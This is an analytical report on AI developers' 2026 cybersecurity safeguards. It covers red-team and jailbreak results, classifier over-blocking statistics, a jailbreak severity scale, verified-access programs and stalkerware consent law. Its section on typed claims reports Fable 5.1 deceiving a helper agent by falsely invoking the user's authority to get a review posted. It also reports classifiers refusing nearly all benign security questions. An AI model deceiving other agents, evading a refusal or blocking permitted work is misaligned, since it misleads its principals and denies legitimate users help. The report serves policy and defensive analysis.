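Before the launch, Anthropic asked several outside groups to get past the safeguards. Most of them tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

The largest test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of a request and not just to risky words. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, obtained one browser exploit after spending five days adapting an earlier technique, but it found no universal jailbreak.

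The UK AI Security Institute made more progress. Within hours its testers got answers to single harmful questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

These results are better than those for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the tests are too different for a fair comparison. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions couldn't automate their attempts through a direct connection to the model or go back to an earlier point after a block, and a real attacker might do both. The tasks Anthropic described involved exploits, ransomware, worms and break-ins, and the company reported no outside test in which someone tried to obtain stalkerware or a denial-of-service tool.

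### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

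The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this revealed nothing dangerous, because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

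Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is the right one, because blocking a result in one product does little to stop attackers if they can get it from another model already on sale.

Anthropic described the reported bypass as routine defensive work but trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier interrupted programmers more often by flagging innocent requests during routine coding and debugging.

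### Four groups of requests

In July, after the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware; denial of service; sending stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
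| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, raising one's privileges | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware, secure coding, studying logs, fixing known flaws | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

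Malware, denial-of-service tools and covert monitoring software all belong to the first group. The entry on malware lists spyware and stalkerware alongside ransomware, wipers and remote-access trojans, so the classifiers treat covert monitoring software as a kind of malware. Denial of service appears in a separate entry on destructive attacks.

The list is stricter than the usage policy, which exempts authorized security work from its rules on malware. The exemption should cover the insurance company's training simulator, which locks dummy files, but the classifiers are supposed to block all ransomware development. Anthropic says in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that its standard verification program doesn't lift that block.

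Load testing isn't on the list. It presumably counts as general IT or cloud administration, which is benign, but a classifier could still misclassify a large test as a DDoS tool.

Reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn what it does, is benign even when the program is malware, so an analyst can ask Fable 5 which files a captured sample steals. But if the sample crashes on the analyst's isolated machine and the analyst asks Fable 5 to fix it, that is arguably "debugging" malware, which is prohibited. OpenAI was more cautious in February, when it listed malware reverse engineering among the uses it supported through its program for verified users.

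### Why some dual-use work is prohibited

All these skills are dual-use to some degree, so Anthropic asks whether attackers or defenders gain more from each. The prohibited activities either have little direct defensive value, are plainly criminal, or can do very serious harm.

For malware, the argument is fairly strong. A criminal whose ransomware has become known to antivirus companies badly needs a new version, while defenders already have plenty of old ones to study, and each new one gives them more work. Reverse engineering mostly helps defenders, because whoever wrote the malware already knows how it works.

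Searching for vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic regards the search as mainly defensive if other available models could have found the same flaw, because the program's owner can fix a flaw once somebody finds it. On Fable 5, it tries to block searches for flaws that only a top expert or an unusually capable model could find. On Fable 5.1, its September model, Anthropic applies a simpler rule. It lets everyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in finished programs, because those are often all that attackers have.

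The weakness of this reasoning is that it applies to whole categories, so the answer can depend on how broad they are. "Malware development" as a whole favors attackers, but it includes the small imitation attacks that defenders write to test a company's alarms, which favor defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software, but prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and the potential harm is high.

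### The safety margin

A classifier produces something like a score for how dangerous an exchange looks, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls the safety margin. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the system is likely to reach only the harmless material near the threshold.

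Some invented numbers show what such a margin can cost. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

- Correct blocks: 99% of 1,000, or 990.
- Wrong blocks: 5% of 999,000, or 49,950.

The system misses only ten harmful requests, but fewer than 2% of the 50,940 requests it blocks are harmful. A blocked user is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the classifier classifies 95% of all requests correctly.

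Now suppose the developer narrows the margin, so that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others. It makes 950 correct blocks and 9,990 wrong ones. It lets through 40 harmful requests and 39,960 innocent ones that the wider margin would have blocked. At these rates, the wider margin wrongly blocks 999 more requests for each additional harmful request it stops.

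If a wrongly blocked request falls back to another model, the block does less harm than a flat refusal, because the user usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This makes a wide safety margin easier to defend. But wrong blocks, like wrong refusals, mostly affect people who do security work.

### How often the classifiers block innocent work

Independent testers who mainly wanted to assess Fable 5's capabilities also measured how often it fell back or refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results.

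The testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Evaluators reported a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents.

The last two figures include Anthropic's separate classifiers for biology, chemistry and AI development, so they are weak evidence about cybersecurity. Vals AI's result is more informative. Benchmark questions harm nobody, so a filter that blocks almost all of them is responding mainly to their subject. Some of the questions may have asked for high-risk work that Anthropic did intend to block, but a rate near 100% is hard to reconcile with a list that classes education, historical vulnerabilities and textbook security practices as benign.

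The rate was much lower in everyday use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that around 5% of a user's natural mix of requests would go to the weaker model, and thought this worth accepting. thezvi argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public without strict safeguards, so users would realistically have had the weaker model all the time.

This is persuasive for most customers, but less so for a security team whose requests nearly all fall back, since that team gets roughly the same help from Fable 5 as from Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommended that such users apply for verified access to Opus instead.

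Anthropic then reduced the number of false alarms. Opus 5's classifiers triggered less often than Fable 5's and let users scan source code for flaws. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic took real cybersecurity traffic from older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. They also caught every example in a separate harmful set, so on these tests at least, the improvement didn't come from letting more attacks through.

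Anthropic's test relies on another language model to judge what counts as defensive, but an outside result also suggests that most of the remaining problems occur close to security work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that refusals were still frequent on tasks near biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, fallback models had to help with 23 of 267 tasks, or about 9%. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Handing that share of tasks to a weaker model is still a nuisance, but it is much less restrictive than refusing nearly everything.

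### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report exposed a practical problem. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.)

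Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total sets a minimum, which evaluators can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

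Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the process and makes the jailbreak informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the Amazon finding would presumably have rated very low.

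The scale is more useful to a government deciding whether to take a model off the market than to victims of ordinary abuse. If a jailbreak reliably made Fable 5 write a basic flooding program or a simple stalkerware app, the capability gain would be close to zero, because people can already download the first and buy the second. The rating would probably be close to zero too, unless the evaluators used their discretion to raise it, even though the availability of similar apps makes no difference to the person whose phone has the stalkerware on it.

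In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Outside testers again had little success with Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers built a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied crucial parts. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked the model 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

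### The default safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a larger version of the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3. Two days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the one above High. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

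OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks. Without outside safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs a version of the two-tier monitor from February around the model.

A newer layer, which OpenAI first used on GPT-5.6, resembles Anthropic's probe. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check reviews it, then either blocks it or lets it continue. An innocent user who triggers this layer should face only a short delay, which seems better than an immediate block when the case is uncertain.

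OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. On these accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do, and the monitors analyze more of each account's activity together. This helps against attackers who spread a project over many conversations. It could also hinder malware analysts, whose ordinary work may make their accounts look risky.

Under the combined safeguards for users without special access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, and 7.4% of requests for help with simulated attacks. Under the safeguards that OpenAI uses for vetted defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9%, respectively.

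OpenAI reported that four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Its own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new techniques that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. These tests concentrated on exploits, as Anthropic's mostly did, so they show little about how Astra handles a request for stalkerware or a flooding tool.

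OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

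## Verified access for security professionals, February to December 2026

When the safeguards block a penetration tester, the tester can explain that the client has agreed to the test, but a criminal can make the same claim. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began instead to check users before a conversation starts and to loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

### Why a typed claim is weak evidence

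Anthropic's behavioral audit scores models on "accepting unverifiable authorization", which means treating an unproven claim as proven and then doing something the model would otherwise decline. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5.

The audit's scenarios cover many subjects besides hacking, so the score doesn't measure how often a false claim would get someone malware. But the weakness matters in practice, since both the extortionist and the espionage group that misused Claude Code in 2025 made such claims.

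Agents sometimes make false claims of this kind to each other, though rarely. In one case that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught, Fable 5.1 asked a helper agent to post a code review, and the helper refused because the order hadn't come from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a second helper and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had typed only "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command. This case had nothing to do with malware, but the second helper was no better able to check the claim than Claude was with the extortionist.

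A model that rejected every claim of permission would be useless to the many testers who do have it. Identity checks can help with this, but they establish only who the user is and what the user does for a living. The developer still has to infer from this that the user's next job is probably legitimate.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on security work, and a small number of organizations got more permissive models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, April 14, 2026) announced that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to reverse engineer compiled programs.

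A week earlier, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to 11 organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described a philosophical split between OpenAI's broad verified access and Anthropic's tightly guarded release. The two approaches differed less than that suggests, because most of OpenAI's thousands of users got ordinary models with fewer interruptions, and GPT-5.4-Cyber went at first only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

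In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI now had three levels of access, with malware analysis in the middle level and penetration testing in the top one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI still blocked password theft and attacks on third parties' systems, even for verified users.

On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current names, Daybreak Blue for defensive work with general-purpose models and Daybreak Red for offensive testing with specialized ones. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red.

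OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login:

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on these requests. It switches off the outside system that screens messages, but the model's refusal training alone still stops nearly every request in the test. Red avoids those refusals by supplying a model with different training. OpenAI's announcement gives no matching figure for how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses plainly criminal requests, so the 95.0% figure shows that the model is useful to testers but not how much it would help an impostor who passed the checks.

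By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI acknowledged that a few had Red as an exception. An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and own a hardware security key, a small physical device required to sign in. OpenAI turns off password sign-in on these accounts and warns that anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Organizations describe their security work and planned tasks when they apply, and Red requires a stricter review. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

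Approval for Blue no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's best models. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse them less often. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that Blue users would get access to Astra's advanced security skills after an initial group of testers, but in November it was still working on this.

Members must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The policy bans dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or "in excess of granted authorization". The last condition covers a tester who has permission to attack one server and then attacks the one next to it. OpenAI's general usage policy doesn't mention a client's consent to security testing, so Daybreak members have a reference to authorization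 that other customers lack.

### Anthropic's program before October

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April, when it released Opus 4.7 with new classifiers. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is a security worker's account of those first weeks. Helton had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The classifiers blocked the request, and the error message referred Helton to the program. Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later.

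The program had one level of access, which lifted many restrictions but not all of them. Anthropic's approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists basic penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker to test an organization's defenses) and bug bounty work among the activities that Anthropic would no longer block by default. The most capable model, Mythos, was available separately through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that secure the most critical software.

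Writing ransomware was supposed to remain off limits. Helton reports that Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway after the approval, and concludes that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, but it suggests that in April the looser setting allowed more than Anthropic intended.

### The three levels of October 6

Anthropic merged the two programs' purposes in October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that defenders need a way past them. The program now has three levels, and each includes the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

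| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, building detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
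| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the cap. If an organization exceeds the cap, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit.

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Companies must supply their registration details. Applicants must also confirm that they protect their accounts with a second login step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, the second step must be one that a phishing page can't capture, and long-lived keys are no longer acceptable.

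Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant already does security testing professionally. An established testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own team must name its leader, document the company's security program, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants must run background checks and work on devices their organization controls.

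Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic expects Defense Access to meet the needs of most critical infrastructure operators.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, but it makes an exception for organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans a system that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

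### What no level permits

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last item will mostly catch criminals who state their intent. Security professionals have no legitimate reason to carry out extortion, but they might have one for denial of service. For example, a retailer might hire a firm to run a simulated DDoS attack on the retailer's website to test whether its protection service reacts. No level of the program permits this attack, even with the retailer's written consent. Ordinary load testing shouldn't need the program.

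Malware isn't on the list, and Red Team Access explicitly covers developing offensive tools. So the insurance company that wants a ransomware simulator for its technicians has a better case than it had under the old single level, if it has a red team that qualifies. It still can't be sure, because Anthropic presents the list as incomplete and its usage policy still applies in full.

### The November usage policy

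Anthropic revised that policy soon afterwards. On October 21, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the new text, which was dated November 12, 2026, so customers could read the new rules at least three weeks before they took effect.

Anthropic's policy exempts authorized security work, and directly afterward Anthropic tells people whose work its real-time safeguards cover that they may apply to the verification program. So Anthropic expects the safeguards to block some work that the policy allows, which fits its statement that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

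That statement corrects an impression Anthropic's own product had given. The error message Helton received in April read that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", although looking through Git settings doesn't violate it. A customer who reads this might reasonably worry about losing the account. Under the November text, a block means only that the classifier flagged the request, and Anthropic would need some other reason to suspect the user.

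However, the policy doesn't entitle anyone to get past the block. It forbids users to deliberately bypass Anthropic's guardrails without the company's authorization, even if their work is legitimate. A tester with a signed contract can ask for a permitted exploit in plain words, but breaks the rules by using a jailbreak to get it. If the request is blocked, the tester can apply to the program or use another tool.

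The simulated DDoS attack is the hardest case. The exemption arguably covers it because the site's owner has authorized the test, but the classifiers should still block it, and Anthropic would not lift the block at any level of the program.

### A malware analyst

An analyst working alone who has captured a password-stealing program may want to know which files it reads and where it sends them. Anthropic's usage policy allows this work, and when the company listed in July what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it classed reverse engineering malware as a benign use. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that the classifiers may interrupt such work anyway.

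The analyst can then apply for Defense Access with a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of the work, and should hear back in about two days. Malware analysis is one of this level's intended uses. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, also supports malware analysis. It requires a hardware key, and its looser safeguards apply only to GPT-6 Sol and older models.

The analyst may also want to write a harmless program that imitates the password stealer, to test a new detection rule. Anthropic doesn't specify which access level this requires. Defense Access covers building detection rules, but imitating attackers falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. An analyst at an antivirus company could ask the employer to apply for the higher level, but an independent analyst could only try the request to find out whether it is allowed.

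### A penetration tester

For example, a chain of shops might hire a five-person security firm to break into its network, under a contract that names the systems the firm may attack. The usage policy allows this work, but the standard classifiers on Fable 5.1 block penetration testing, so the firm applies for Red Team Access. It has no accreditation, so it uses the route for small firms and submits its registration, two certificates and a redacted report. While it waits, it gets Defense Access if it already qualifies for it.

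Anthropic approves the application after two weeks or more, but the tester still can't use the new access on the shops' network because approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for clients needs a second application, usually as a "managed service", which takes about another week. The firm has to explain who operates the model and what clients receive. Its staff must review everything they deliver, and clients may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic can remove the firm from the program if it skips the second application.

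OpenAI's rules are simpler here but less clear. Daybreak Red allows testing on systems that the owner has explicitly authorized the user to test, which fits the contract with the shops. But OpenAI also restricts Daybreak to "approved internal use" and forbids extending it to customers. This probably means that the firm's staff may test a client's network but may not let the client use the model, though a cautious firm would want OpenAI to confirm that.

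Anthropic warns that approved users at all levels may still have permitted work refused or blocked, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even for Red. Approval also doesn't prove that any particular test is legitimate. The firm has shown that it is a real business with qualified staff, but neither company's published requirements make it submit each client's contract before a test begins. If a tester mistypes an address or attacks a former employer out of revenge, the only remaining safeguards are the classifiers' remaining blocks and later monitoring.

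### Who gets left out

Both companies reserve their higher levels for organizations, which puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, though they find many of the flaws that companies later fix. A bug bounty hunter can get Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but writing exploits requires the higher level, Red Team Access. The demonstration a bounty program requires is often close to an exploit, and the hunter may be paid more for writing a full one.

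In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justified keeping direct access narrow by arguing that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model freely. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert is much safer, so Anthropic began to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. It also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Claude Security works well for a company that wants its own code fixed, but it does little for a researcher who studies other people's software, because it is sold to enterprises and scans only code the customer owns.

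Other applicants may fail because of where they are or whom they serve. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organization works in, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. The company is more cautious about organizations whose main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies. Its concerns about diversion are understandable, but an honest security firm can do little to resolve them.

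### Who decides

The blogger jcmunera objected in the spring that Anthropic was, "intentionally or not", helping to define how access control for security work would operate. That objection has grown stronger since then. If the best tools for testing networks come from two companies, their eligibility rules start to resemble a professional license, although no legislature or professional body wrote them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government takes part in decisions about the highest level of access. This answers the complaint about private power, but it may not reassure a European grid operator.

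OpenAI anticipated the objection in April, when it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. Its identity check and hardware key fit that description. But OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a subjective criterion that presumably favors well-known firms.

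An applicant rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days and keeps access to the ordinary models in the meantime. This makes rejection less disruptive, but reapplying so soon is unlikely to help an applicant rejected for its choice of customers, since it will still have the same ones.

### The comparison with banks

Helton compares these programs to the "know your customer" rules for banks, and OpenAI uses the same term for its identity checks. Under American law, a bank must verify who is opening an account. It must then learn what the customer's normal activity looks like so that it can spot unusual payments, and it must examine high-risk customers more closely. Helton sees all three steps in Anthropic's approach. The program ties an identity to the account, the classifiers flag suspicious requests, and offensive security work gets an extra review.

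The first and third parallels are close. The second is looser, because a classifier that blocks a request about malware reacts mainly to the subject and may have no data on what the customer usually does. Account monitoring is closer to what a bank does, which is one reason both companies are reluctant to give verified users complete privacy.

The larger difference is that banks carry out these checks because statutes made them answerable for what criminal customers did with the money, and deliberate ignorance was no defense. An AI developer currently chooses how strict to be. Helton couldn't tell whether Anthropic had acted out of concern for safety or to protect itself in a future lawsuit, and doubted that the checks would help in court if they didn't work. A developer has a commercial reason to approve paying customers and a reputational reason to reject doubtful ones. Neither company's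 description of its program includes a rejection rate, which would show which reason has more influence.

### Privacy and stolen accounts

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. This is accurate about the surveillance, but some filters remain. A penetration test of a hospital produces a list of ways to break into its systems, and under the normal terms some of that material would be stored on the AI developer's servers. The hospital may not have known this when it signed the contract.

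The companies reply that they can't detect misuse without seeing how their models are used. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models for customers who want it to retain no data, especially those who reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic's planned storage system is a compromise that would keep records on infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is available, a firm whose clients forbid outside storage must get one of the existing exemptions or go without verified access.

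Verification also makes an account more attractive to steal. Attackers such as the French-speaking hacktivist already use stolen API keys, and a key belonging to an approved red team would give a thief far more access than an ordinary one. An identity check doesn't prevent this, because the thief is using a genuine identity.

This explains why so many of the requirements concern logins. A hardware key stops someone who has only a password. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off in Codex until the user turns it on. Anthropic requires administrators to switch API keys off entirely for the two higher levels in its developer console. Until December 15, Defense Access accepts keys that expire within seven days. A thief could do a great deal in that time, since the credential theft Google described in September took less than six hours.

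## Rules on monitoring software up to November 2026: whose consent counts

Although an AI developer can check that a penetration tester works for a real security firm, it can't easily find out whether a man who wants an app to track his girlfriend's phone has her consent. The verified access programs for security work don't try to, so a coding agent has to judge such a request mostly from what the user types and what the code does.

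Monitoring software is harder to judge from its code than malware or denial-of-service tools are. A program that locks files and displays a ransom demand is suspicious whoever asks for it, and an attack tool needs a target, whose address may reveal the attacker's intent. But a family location app, a company's device manager and stalkerware can all use the same code to read a phone's position, send it to a server and draw it on a map. They differ in whom they watch, whether that person knows, and whether the software hides. An agent can often spot the hiding, because someone has to ask for it, but it usually has to rely on the user to say who is being watched and whether that person knows.

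Abusers may not need purpose-built software. Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues found in 2018 that most apps that people could use to spy on a partner were dual-use products, such as child-safety and anti-theft apps. Even if a model refused every request for stalkerware, an abuser could still misuse an ordinary family tracker.

### American law on selling stalkerware

Section 2512 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to make, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors have applied it to phone apps. They don't have to prove that the software damaged anything, so the section is better suited to prosecuting stalkerware sellers than the main computer crime statute. It also covers people who advertise an ordinary device for secret interception,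 so a seller can't always avoid liability by citing the product's innocent uses. An app that reports only a phone's location probably falls outside the section, because a location isn't a message that anyone has sent.

Prosecutors rarely charge stalkerware makers. In January 2026, Bryan Fleming, the owner of a Michigan company, pleaded guilty to selling pcTattletale, which he marketed as a way to catch cheating partners. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, federal investigators began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021.

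The program recorded a video of all activity on the victim's device each time someone used it, and the buyer could watch from a remote dashboard. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reported that a judge sentenced Fleming to supervised release and a $5,000 fine. His was the first stalkerware conviction since 2014, when the maker of StealthGenie also avoided prison but had to pay $500,000.

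Fleming's marketing made the case against him easier. He advertised to people who wanted to spy on their spouses secretly, and an undercover agent dealt with him while posing as a customer and marketing affiliate. Someone who has a coding agent write a single app for private use doesn't advertise or have customers. Section 2512 covers making and possessing such an app as well as selling it, but investigators would have much less evidence to find.

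The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without proving a crime. In its first stalkerware case, in 2019, it settled with Retina-X Studios on terms that resembled a consent policy. Buyers of the company's apps would have to state that they were monitoring a child, an employee, or another adult who had agreed in writing. The apps also had to show an icon with their name on the monitored phone, and only a parent who had installed the app on a child's phone could remove the icon.

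The agency was stricter with SpyFone. In 2021 it banned the company's chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from offering any monitoring products. SpyFone had required buyers to turn off security protections on the phones they wanted to monitor, which exposed the victims to other attackers too. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to cancel or loosen the order, and it refused on December 8, 2025, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025). (EPIC is a privacy advocacy group that had filed comments in the case.)

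In describing its complaint, the FTC objected that SpyFone let buyers monitor devices "without device-owner knowledge". That wording covers most victims, but not those whose phones belong to the person spying on them.

### Two tests in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current usage policy has different consent rules for monitoring devices and tracking people. The section on computer systems bans creating or installing tools to intercept communications or monitor devices "without authorization of the system owner". The section on surveillance bans targeting or tracking a person or their property "without that person's consent", whether by following their location, online activities, communications or associations.

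The surveillance section also bans building or improving tools designed for the kinds of surveillance it prohibits. Without this clause, someone who only wrote stalkerware could argue that they had not tracked anybody.

The two tests give different answers for some ordinary devices. In the first two rows below, the monitoring is secret.

| What the user wants to monitor | Has the device's owner authorized it? | Has the watched person consented? |
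|---|---|---|
| A partner's own phone | No | No |
| A phone the abuser bought and still owns | Yes | No |
| An employer's laptop | Yes | Only if the employee has agreed |
| A young child's tablet | Yes, if the parent owns it | A young child can't meaningfully consent |

Both clauses clearly forbid the monitoring when the phone is the partner's own, even if the user knows the passcode or is married to the owner.

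### The phone the abuser bought

Suppose a man buys a phone, pays its monthly bill and lets his wife use it. He asks a coding agent for an app that copies her messages to him and doesn't appear among her other apps. This is stalkerware by any ordinary definition, but he owns the phone and has authorized the monitoring, so the device clause allows it. The exemption at the end of the computer section also seems to help him, because it covers tool development on systems the user owns.

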